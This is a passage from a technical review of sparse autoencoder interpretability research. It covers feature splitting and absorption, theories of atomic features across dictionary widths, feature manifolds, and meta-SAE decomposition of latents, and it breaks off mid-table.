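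Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that explains this. For any two latents in an optimal dictionary, suppose we subtract the mean from the second latent's activation and rescale the result so that its lowest value is −1. Then the negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these rescaled values on tokens where the first latent is off.

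For two unrelated latents that fire rarely, this range usually covers every possible cosine, so both can stay in the dictionary. But suppose one latent fires on dogs and the other on labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so its only value is −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, making the two directions identical, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both as separate latents. It can avoid the conflict by splitting "dog" into breeds, since a token is then about one breed or another.

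When the test text resembled the training text, Dorrell found no pair that broke the condition among 3,700 frequently active latents of a GPT-2 SAE. Dorrell did find violations on French and German Wikipedia articles and on code, and most were hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words in English fired throughout French articles, including every time a grammatical latent fired. Two latents that are unrelated in one body of text can therefore be related in another, with one more general than the other. This means the training text, like width, affects how finely an SAE divides concepts.

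The same theory explains why an optimal narrow dictionary can have gaps. The dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is off. It can't leave out a feature that occurs only when an existing latent is active, because that latent's direction has to absorb the feature's direction. The "make sure" latent fits this account, since the phrase can appear in text on almost any subject. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and they apply to dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and no encoder constraint.

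A wider dictionary can have a lower loss even when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two latents, one for each cloud. Narrower latents alone are therefore not evidence of finer features.

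### Feature absorption

Sometimes the general latent remains in the wider dictionary but stops firing on some of the inputs it describes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They studied it in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words because the correct answers are known.

One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The direction of the "short" latent had a component along "starts with S" about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of S information. Deleting the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component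 from its direction, deleting it had no significant effect.

Sparsity explains why this happens. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one, and suppose "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Shi and colleagues consider a dictionary with encoder rows $w_1 - \delta w_2$ and $w_2$ and decoder directions $w_1$ and $w_2 + \delta w_1$. The number $\delta$ runs from 0, where there is no absorption, to 1, where it is complete. On the word "short", the latents have activations $1-\delta$ and 1, and their contributions add up to

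$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty on this token falls steadily from 2 to 1. If every decoder direction must have length one, the penalty still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. Training can therefore drift towards absorption without passing through a worse solution.

Chanin and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the general latent stopped firing on tokens where both were present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The general latent's decoder direction stayed correct, so a comparison based on decoder cosine, including the one used in stitching, would count it as the same latent as before.

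Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting. The general latent has in effect become a latent for "starts with S, except for the words that have their own latents", so it no longer fires with those latents.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, at rates that rose with width and sparsity. A wider dictionary has a greater number of specific latents that can take over part of a general one. In a benchmark reviewed by Shi and colleagues, widening SAEs from about 4,000 to about 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for all seven types tested but worsened absorption for six of them. The exception was a type trained so that smaller, nested parts of the dictionary also work by themselves.

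The absorption rates are rough. They are probably too low, because Chanin and colleagues count a case only if one latent clearly takes over and the general latent is completely inactive. Their test also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. Shi and colleagues add that the test's thresholds were set by hand and that nobody has estimated its false positive rate.

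### Do splits reflect distinctions in the model?

Some of the finer latents in a wider dictionary reflect differences in the model's activations that affect its predictions. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is easy to read from the weights, and found that the finer latents for mathematical text favoured different next words.

However, this does not show that the model lacks the general feature. The activation for "the" in an algebra text could be the sum of a general mathematical feature and an algebraic one, and the objective would still favour one latent for both. The experiment on "short" found a hidden general component of this kind, and the model was using it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives punctuation as another possible case. A wide SAE might have separate latents for commas, full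 stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour.

Other splits look arbitrary. In one of the best-studied tasks for GPT-2 Small, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. One variable in this task is which of two positions a name occupies. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues found this two-valued variable spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small and mostly separate sets of prompts with no apparent meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play distinct causal roles. One way to test a split would be to remove each of its latents in turn and compare the effects on the model's output.

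The right level of detail also depends on the purpose. In one of the Gemma SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and those starting with an uppercase "L". Each is easy to interpret, but for some questions a single latent covering both cases could be more useful. Leask and colleagues tested how well one latent could classify text in eight datasets, on tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy did not rise or fall consistently with width, and the pattern varied between datasets. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

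Width can also change the result of a test on individual latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores latents by the role their decoder directions play in the model's attention layers. If several latents share a concept, each gets only a fraction of the score a single latent for that concept would get. The paper offers this as one reason fewer latents passed its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, where the dictionary was larger.

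A narrow dictionary avoids some of these problems, but when it has fewer latents than there are features, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together. Chanin and colleagues named this feature hedging in a later paper, and it gets worse as the dictionary narrows. Shi and colleagues note that such a merged latent is a mistake only if the network represents the features separately, since the network may have merged them itself.

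## Do very wide dictionaries settle on a fixed set of features?

Widening a dictionary might keep replacing its latents indefinitely, or it might eventually produce latents that further widening preserves. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case for a fixed set. They argue that if a network's representations are sparse sums of features from a fixed list, a wider dictionary should keep the common features that a narrower one found and add rarer ones. This account fits the stitching experiments by Leask and colleagues, which found latents in wide dictionaries that narrow ones lacked. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how the account could fail if training uses most of the extra latents to cover one continuous feature ever more finely.

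### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues start from one postulate. There are $M$ directions of length one, which they call atoms, and every representation $f(x)$ is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of them with positive weights:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are the atoms, and $z(x)$ lists their strengths on input $x$. The atoms must also be far enough from linear dependence that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, the norm of any weighted sum of up to $2K$ atoms is at least $\gamma$ times the norm of its vector of weights. This is a stronger form of the spark condition, so each representation has only one sparse code.

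The earlier uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries of the same width and sparsity. Peng and colleagues also allow these to differ. They assume that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together with many different combinations of strengths. Under this assumption, a dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly needs at least $K$ latents per input. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it must use at least $2K$ on some inputs, and if it has $M$ latents and uses $K$ per input, its latents must be the atoms themselves.

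In the proof, the inputs that use a given set of $K$ atoms fill a $K$-dimensional space. An alternative dictionary has only finitely many sets of latents, and finitely many smaller spaces cannot cover a larger one, so a single set of latents must span that space. Suppose the alternative has the same width and sparsity. Two sets of atoms that share exactly one atom have spaces that meet in a line, and the matching sets of latents must meet in the same line, so that atom is also a latent. To rule out a narrower dictionary, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the latents that reconstruct it. They show that if the alternative uses fewer than $2K$ latents per input, every atom can be paired with a different latent, so the alternative must have at least as many latents as there are atoms.

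For almost every choice of atom directions, a narrower dictionary needs far more active latents on some inputs. In a 3,072-dimensional space, for example, an exact dictionary with 10 percent fewer latents than atoms would need at least 308.

### Why wider dictionaries should keep common features

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the $m$ most common. Suppose an SAE with $m$ latents uses exactly $K$ per input and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Then it contains a close copy of every atom for which

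$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ shrinks and more atoms pass the test.

The argument combines a bound on the loss with the intersection trick from the uniqueness proof. A dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms has a loss of at most $K\,T(m)$, so the SAE's loss can't be much larger. If an atom is common compared with everything left out, the SAE must accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain it. Peng and colleagues show that accurately reconstructing all combinations of a given set of $K$ atoms requires one set of $K$ latents with almost the same span. Intersecting these spans over many sets that contain atom $i$ leaves a single latent along that atom.

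The intersection isolates atom $i$ only if, for every other atom, $i$ sometimes occurs without it. If two atoms always occurred together, every intersection containing one would also contain the other. The theorem also requires the strengths to vary over their whole range and the SAE's sparsity $k$ to equal $K$, but nobody knows $K$ for a real model.

Hierarchies break the requirement that features occur separately, because a text about dogs is always about pets. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of the theorem for families of one parent and two children. Applied to "pet", "cat" and "dog", it implies that if an SAE has only one latent for the family, the best direction is a mixture that fires on all pets. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet and cat" and one for "pet and dog", so neither fires on all pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent. The parent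 should therefore disappear at intermediate widths and return at larger ones.

The general latent's return depends on the parent and child features varying in strength independently. In the earlier example of mathematics and algebra, the strengths were fixed, so extra width would never bring the general latent back. Whether the atomic theory's prediction holds for hierarchies therefore depends on how a network varies the strength of general and specific features, which the theory does not specify.

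Peng and colleagues verified the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It is still unclear how well real representations satisfy the proofs' assumptions.

### Persistence across widths

They tested the theory on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions), two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts at nine widths from 512 to 131,072, with $k$ rising from 32 to 128.

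A latent counts as persistent if it has a one-to-one match with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary. At width 4,096, about 70 percent of latents persisted through five wider dictionaries, the largest of which was 32 times as wide. The last column gives the share of latents with a match in a second SAE of the same width, trained with a different random seed.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
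|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The number of persistent Gemini latents grows from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the recovery principle implies. At width 32,768, nearly half of the latents do not reappear with a new seed even at the same width, so widening may have little to do with most of the failures to persist. At width 512, almost all latents reappear with a new seed, but only 59 percent persist. About a third of that dictionary must therefore be directions that are reproducible at that width but disappear at some larger one. Peng and colleagues interpret such latents as mixtures of atoms.

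Frequent latents are more likely to persist. At the three widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was strongly active more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 82 percent of pairs for Gemini and 82 to 92 percent for Nemotron. This supports the idea that dictionaries recover common features before rare ones. Lim and colleagues found a much weaker link between frequency and agreement across seeds in language models, but they excluded very rare latents.

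A decoder cosine of 0.7 is a lenient test. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation of their activations, with the same 0.7 cut-off. By that measure, 59.7 percent of Gemini latents and 66.4 percent of Nemotron latents persisted at width 4,096. This is stronger evidence of persistence than the cosine matches, because a latent that wider dictionaries split into several narrow ones would usually fail the correlation test.

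Different sparsity settings account for part of the change. When Peng and colleagues replaced the 4,096-latent SAEs, which had $k = 32$, with ones trained at $k = 128$, persistence fell to 58.7 percent for Gemini and 63.6 percent for Nemotron. The theory requires the right $k$ but doesn't specify its value, so it couldn't have predicted that the lower setting would give higher persistence.

### Persistence across training data

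The theory also implies that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a full collection of texts and on four subsets of it. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. Among principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15 percent matched, and the median was 1 percent.

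Principal components are an easy baseline to beat. When two components have similar variances, a small change in the data can rotate them, so a poor match is weak evidence about the underlying features. SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds would be a harder baseline. Seed comparisons at neighbouring widths suggest that such SAEs would share between 54 and 87 percent of their latents, so changing the texts probably eliminates a substantial share of the matches.

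Eight of the ten possible pairs of collections also have datasets in common, so the SAEs being compared were trained on some of the same texts. The two exceptions are the Wikipedia-based datasets against the rest, and two random halves of the datasets. The range of 26 to 59 percent therefore mixes easier and harder tests of agreement.

### Parents that vanish and return

Peng and colleagues tested the hierarchies on categories with known answers: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 places, and the classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they chose the single latent and threshold that best identified its members in one half of the data, then scored that pair on the other half. Average scores at every level of each hierarchy were highest at width 65,536 or 131,072. Some of that improvement is expected, since a wider dictionary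 offers more latents to choose from.

Words beginning with "a" show a parent that disappears and returns. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter start on which the best latent for "a" fires:

| Width | $k$ | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

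At width 2,048 the latent misses most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", for which the dictionary has separate latents. At the largest width a general latent covers all four groups again, but $k$ changed along with the width. When Peng and colleagues trained the narrower SAEs with $k = 128$ as well, the dip disappeared. Widening the dictionary seems to cause the loss when $k$ stays at 32, but we don't know whether further widening alone would reverse it, because no SAE wider than 4,096 had $k = 32$.

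This suggests that some of the splitting and absorption in published SAEs comes from setting $k$ too small. It doesn't confirm the prediction that parents return because the dictionary is wide enough.

Peng and colleagues also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for hierarchies without using known categories. They found 114,762 parent–child pairs, such as music and jazz, by looking for latents that are usually active when a more specific one is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of evidence can link unrelated latents. In one of its SAEs, a latent for time expressions such as "weekdays" appeared to be the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on political words. Peng and colleagues ignore weak activations and exclude parents that are common everywhere, which should remove many such errors. But they chose the published examples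 by hand, so the total is not a count of real hierarchies.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Peng and colleagues concede that the recovery principle gives weak guarantees. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $i^{-2}$, the number of atoms that a dictionary must recover grows only as the square root of its width, so the guaranteed share shrinks as the dictionary grows. Ignoring a constant factor, the guarantee covers 64 latents in a dictionary of 4,096 and about 360 in one of 131,072.

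The constant $C$ makes the guarantee much weaker. Multiplying out the steps of the proof for $K = 32$ gives a $C$ above $10^{3000}$. Because an atom can be active on at most 100% of inputs, the theorem guarantees nothing until the omitted atoms are together active on less than one input in $10^{3000}$. At that point the dictionary already has room for every atom that will ever occur. The true constant may be much smaller, since this value comes from the proof method.

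Peng and colleagues simulated data from 4,096 known atoms, eight per input, and trained SAEs on it at several widths with the correct $k$. Judged by activations, 94 to 96 percent of latents persisted, even with a cut-off of 0.8. For the embedding models, only 60 to 66 percent persisted at width 4,096, with a looser cut-off of 0.7. The gap could mean that $k$ was wrong for the embeddings, that their SAEs needed more training, or that the embeddings are not sparse sums of atoms.

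The tests also cannot establish the postulate by themselves. The theory implies some persistence but no particular amount, so 70 percent supports it, but 40 percent doesn't count against it. Other structures in the data could produce persistent latents too, because any training run is likely to find a common and distinctive topic.

The evidence is also limited to text embeddings. An embedding summarises an entire text, while an activation inside a language model belongs to one token and contains whatever later layers need to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. In language models, the absorption results described earlier point the other way, since wider SAEs generally did worse. Under the atomic theory, too small a $k$ could explain those results, but nobody has tested that explanation across a comparable range of widths.

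### Covering one feature with ever more latents

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of dividing latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n)$ is the loss on that feature with $n$ latents. For a feature that is simply present or absent, one latent is enough and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, which is the same result as the recovery principle.

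A continuous feature, by contrast, can take up many latents. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle of radius one. Four latents along the axes can reconstruct every point, but a point halfway between two axes needs both at 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. A latent pointing straight at it would incur a penalty of 1. Each extra latent therefore lowers the loss slightly by covering a shorter arc, and the circle could hold dozens before the loss levelled off. If the feature is common, these small gains may outweigh the gain from giving a rare feature its first latent.

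To see when this happens, Michaud and colleagues suppose that $p_i$ falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent brings the same gain wherever it goes, so $n_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, it grows only as

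$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. One continuous feature is enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous and its loss fell slowly, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

### What the data say about real SAEs

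The data could not show which case applies to real SAEs, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both unknown. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly firing rates fall from the most to the least common latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs. They found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 and took these to imply an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. But by their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which gives $\alpha$ values of −0.26 and −0.43, both on the harmless side of the threshold. Neither estimate is reliable, because absorption and the division of continuous features both change how often latents fire.

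To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres. In six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. When they let the feature's strength vary, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, because the SAEs had learned one latent for each direction along each axis. They call this probably the strongest argument against their worry, because the strength of real features appears to vary too.

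They also looked for large groups of nearly parallel latents, which should appear when latents finely cover a shape. They found few in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined, those neighbours never fired. An SAE trained on the image model Inception v1 had many nearly parallel latents, though some could be duplicates.

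Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, provide indirect evidence that the shape of the activations matters in language models. They analysed 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and measured how fast reconstruction improves with width at each layer. The dimension and curvature of the activations predicted this rate better than depth alone did. Six layers had SAEs at enough different widths to estimate the error that no increase in width would remove. This error tended to be larger where the activations had higher dimension and curvature. It would be zero if the atomic postulate held exactly and $k$ were right. It could also come from a wrong $k$ or from activity that is not sparse, and reconstruction error does not measure what individual latents represent.

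Continuous features are also compatible with Peng and colleagues' results. They found that twelve latents related to months reproduce a loop formed by the 366 dates of the year, and they argue that such shapes can arise from discrete atoms that fire together. But we would also expect twelve latents that each cover part of the year if an SAE had divided a continuous circle. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know whether a wider dictionary still has twelve such latents.

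### When feature counts level off

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of that test in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons to decide whether groups of four bits contain an even or odd number of ones, a task with a limited number of meaningful features. They then trained ReLU SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents and estimated the effective number of features from how evenly the total activation was spread over the latents. Latents that fire rarely or weakly add little to this estimate.

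With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept rising across all the widths tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

Stronger sparsity doesn't always help, since Peng and colleagues found that general latents disappear when $k$ is too small. The two results suggest that dictionaries settle within a range of sparsity and fail in different ways on either side of it. The synthetic experiment by Bhalla and colleagues described earlier had the same pattern. The range depends on the data, and nobody knows where it lies for a language model. A steady count also doesn't show that the latents are the same at each width, because the measure gives only their effective number.

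### A measurement that would separate the two views

The most direct test would follow one known continuous feature, such as the day of the week or the year, through dictionaries of increasing width on the same language-model layer. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the number of latents covering that feature grows in proportion to the dictionary's width if $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, and more slowly if $\beta$ is greater. The number stops growing if the loss on the feature levels off or if the feature consists of a few atoms. An experimenter would also need to count the unrelated features that first appear at each width, since a wider dictionary can add latents for the known feature and still represent new ones.

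Bhalla and colleagues offer a way to find the group of latents involved in a feature that researchers have not identified in advance. They fit a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other. When they tested this on synthetic data, the groups matched the shapes they had built into the data.

The experimenter would have to compare latents' activations as well as their decoder cosines, because narrow latents can share a broad latent's direction while each fires on only some of its inputs, as in the idealised split described earlier. They would also have to repeat the series at several values of $k$ and with more than one seed at each width. Otherwise a change in sparsity or an unlucky seed could look like an effect of width, as it could in the tests on embedding models.

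## Can one latent be broken down into others?

Many latents in a wide dictionary are roughly sums of a few directions from a much smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues found this by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE, and it is the main evidence that latents are not atomic. Peng and colleagues have since done the reverse, writing a latent from a narrow dictionary as a sum of latents from a wide one. Which latents count as the parts therefore depends on the dictionary one starts from.

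### Why a wide dictionary merges independent features

In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, suppose that every feature has its own direction, all perpendicular and of length one, and that each activation is the sum of one colour and one shape. A dictionary of six latents and a dictionary of nine both reconstruct a blue square exactly:

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
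| Reconstruction | 1 × "blue" + 1 × "square" | 1.41 × "blue square" |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 2 | 1.41 |
| Latent for blue in general | Yes | No |

Unlike in absorption, neither feature implies the other, since any colour can occur with any shape, yet the sparsity term still favours merging them.

Merging requires a wider dictionary, though. Covering 30 colours and 30 shapes takes 900 merged latents but only 60 separate ones. Merging also makes the reconstruction less accurate when the strengths of the two features vary independently. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, a "blue square" latent leaves at least 10 percent of the activation's squared length unexplained.

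*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether SAEs merge features, using a tiny network with four known features. Each input contained one of two x features and one of two y features. The network stored them in a plane, with the x features at opposite ends of one axis and the y features at opposite ends of the other. SAEs with an L1 penalty mostly learned directions near the diagonals, which combine an x feature with a y feature, and did so most cleanly when the features' strengths varied independently. Penalizing the cosines between latents didn't prevent this, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four true directions.

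The training objective can explain why the SAEs learned the diagonals. In the discussion below the post, a reader pointed out that latents along the diagonals need smaller activations. If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an exact code has an average L1 penalty of 1 along the axes and 0.94 along the diagonals. Both codes use two latents, so nothing in the objective favours the axes. Anders accepted the criticism and agreed that when the two strengths were always equal, the data's actual features were not the ones the experiment had assumed.

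In another version, 75 percent of the inputs contained only one feature. The axes then have a lower average penalty than the diagonals, 0.63 compared with 0.77, but some SAEs still learned diagonals, probably because training settled on a worse solution.

Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the true features when there are many possible combinations, because each combination is then much rarer than its parts. If so, SAEs trained on language models should mostly merge features that often occur together. This probably happens with people's names, since a text about Einstein is nearly always about a famous scientist born in Germany.

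### How a meta-SAE works

Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents with what they call a meta-SAE. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a trained SAE. Theirs had 49,152 latents and read the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, so each decoder direction is a list of 768 numbers.
2. Treat the decoder directions as training data. Each direction plays the part that one token's activation plays for an ordinary SAE, and no text is involved.
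3. Train a second SAE on them. Theirs was a BatchTopK SAE with 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, of which four on average were active on each direction. With so few training examples, they went through the whole set 2,000 times.
4. Label the results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each latent from text that activates it. It then described what the latents that share a meta-latent have in common.

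If $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, the second SAE approximates each of the first SAE's decoder directions as

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_{ij}\,m_j$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector and about four of the weights $g_{ij}$ are above zero. These approximations explained 55 percent of the variance in the 49,152 directions. Leask and colleagues give three examples:

| Latent | Meta-latents active on its direction |
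|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists and their work; prominent people; outer space; German; electricity; a capital E at the start of a word |
| Rugby | Playing sport; an R at the start of a word; Ireland; leagues; actions in general |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

Most of these parts make sense. The spelling parts also fit absorption, where the latent for "short" takes on some of the direction for "starts with S".

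To test meta-latent descriptions on more than a few examples, Leask and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of its meta-latents and asked which of five latent descriptions they fitted best. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This is an easy test because the other four options were random latents. Knowing that a latent has something to do with science would often be enough to pick out "Einstein". The result shows that the meta-latents carry information about a latent's subject, but GPT-4o-mini could also choose correctly from a list of loosely related topics.

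Most of the 2,304 meta-latents also had a close counterpart, by decoder cosine similarity, in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues then replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is their best evidence that wide dictionaries reuse what narrow ones contain, because the narrow SAE was trained without the wide dictionary.

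### How much the decomposition leaves out

The meta-latents leave a large share of the variance, 45 percent, unexplained. Decoder directions have length one, so if their average is small, explaining 55 percent of the variance corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.74 between a latent and its reconstruction. Under the 0.7 threshold used to compare seeds, such a reconstruction would only just count as the same latent as the original. The unexplained part may be noise or further shared parts that four meta-latents can't capture, but it could also be whatever is specific to Einstein.

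Still, the result is far above chance. If the 49,152 directions and the 2,304 meta-latents were random, the best four meta-latents would account for only about 5 percent of a direction's squared length. The directions in the wide dictionary therefore share a great deal of structure. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* takes this to mean that some superposition remains in the dictionary.

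However, a meta-SAE is itself an SAE, so the doubts about seeds and width apply to it too. With 49,152 meta-latents it could copy every direction, and each latent would then have a single part, itself. With 2,304 it has to find parts that many latents share, and each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents on average. The number of parts a latent appears to have therefore depends partly on the width and sparsity chosen for the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues based these results on a single meta-SAE trained on 49,152 examples. Ordinary SAEs learn different latents across seeds even when trained on billions of tokens, so a second seed might well have divided the Einstein latent differently.

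The training data also weight concepts differently from an ordinary SAE's, because each decoder direction counts once, however often its latent fires. A concept that the wide SAE has split into fifty rare latents therefore has fifty times the weight of one that it covers with a single common latent. This favours meta-latents for the concepts that the wide SAE split most finely.

A readable decomposition also need not match any step in the network's computation. GPT-2 might activate separate representations of "German" and "scientist" when it reads "Einstein", or it might look up "Einstein" in one step and add a single vector that makes German and scientific words more likely later in the text. In both cases the latent's direction would overlap with those for "German" and "scientist", so a meta-SAE would return the same parts. Researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect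 on the model to distinguish the two cases. Chanin and colleagues did this for one component when they removed "starts with S" from the direction for "short", but the meta-SAE procedure includes no such step.

### Decomposition in the other direction

In the colour and shape example, the direction of the merged latent is an exact sum of two latents from the narrow dictionary:

$$\text{blue square} = \frac{\text{blue} + \text{square}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

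Anyone who starts from the six latents will conclude that "blue square" is a compound. But someone who starts from the nine can also build "blue". Adding the three latents "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" gives a direction proportional to

$$3\,\text{blue} + \text{circle} + \text{square} + \text{triangle}$$

whose cosine with "blue" is $3/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.87. Subtracting a fixed vector, as an SAE's decoder offset allows, removes the shapes and leaves exactly "blue". From this side, "blue" is the compound and means what three more specific latents have in common.

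"Blue square" decomposes into two parts and "blue" into three. With 30 colours and 30 shapes, "blue square" would still need two parts, but "blue" would need 30. The shorter decomposition is a reason to prefer the six latents, but a much weaker one for real dictionaries, where neither decomposition is exact.

Peng and colleagues decomposed latents in this second direction. They call a latent that mixes simpler ones a molecule. They used the 131,072 latents of their widest dictionary for Gemini Embedding 2 as stand-ins for the simpler ones, or atoms. Their main example is a latent from the 4,096-latent dictionary that fires on the word "transform" but also on a question about Autobots, the heroes of the Transformers franchise.

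To find its parts, they first chose the wide-dictionary direction that pointed most nearly the same way. They subtracted what it explained, chose the best direction for the remainder, refitted all the weights, and repeated this until the squared error was below 0.05. This took 17 latents, and their weighted sum had a cosine of 0.975 with the original. The five with the largest positive weights were:

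| Wide-dictionary latent | Weight |
|---|---|
| The word "transform" and its relatives | 0.68 |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.20 |
| Change in general | 0.17 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.16 |
| Rotations, reflections and similar operations in mathematics | 0.06 |

This fit is much closer than the meta-SAE's, but it uses 17 parts instead of about four and chooses them from 131,072 candidates instead of 2,304. It is also a single example, which Peng and colleagues present as an illustration. They count about 70 percent of the latents at this width as having a match in every wider dictionary, so for most latents, one wide-dictionary latent accounts for a large part of the direction. The "transform" latent could well be among them, since one part dominates it. A cosine of 0.7 therefore doesn't rule out that the narrower latent is a mixture.

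### Sums that mean "both" and sums that mean "either"

The Einstein and "transform" latents are both sums of directions, but the Einstein latent fires on text about someone who is both a scientist and famous, while the "transform" latent can fire on text about either the toys or the mathematics, and seldom both. We can't tell from the direction $(\text{blue}+\text{square})/\sqrt{2}$ alone whether a latent fires on blue squares or on anything that is blue or square. The second would be a sensible compromise if the SAE had only one latent available for two features that rarely occur together.

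A meta-SAE uses only the decoder, so it misses differences in when latents fire, which depends on the encoder. Peng and colleagues found that many inputs that activate the wide SAE's latent for change don't activate the "transform" latent, even though change makes up part of the "transform" latent's direction.

Their latents for words beginning with "a" show how far direction and firing can come apart. They expressed each latent's direction as a weighted sum of directions from the widest dictionary, here restricted to the best latents for "a" and for two-letter starts such as "ab". The table leaves out small terms:

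| Width | Direction | Words in "ab" that activate it | Words in "ap" that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
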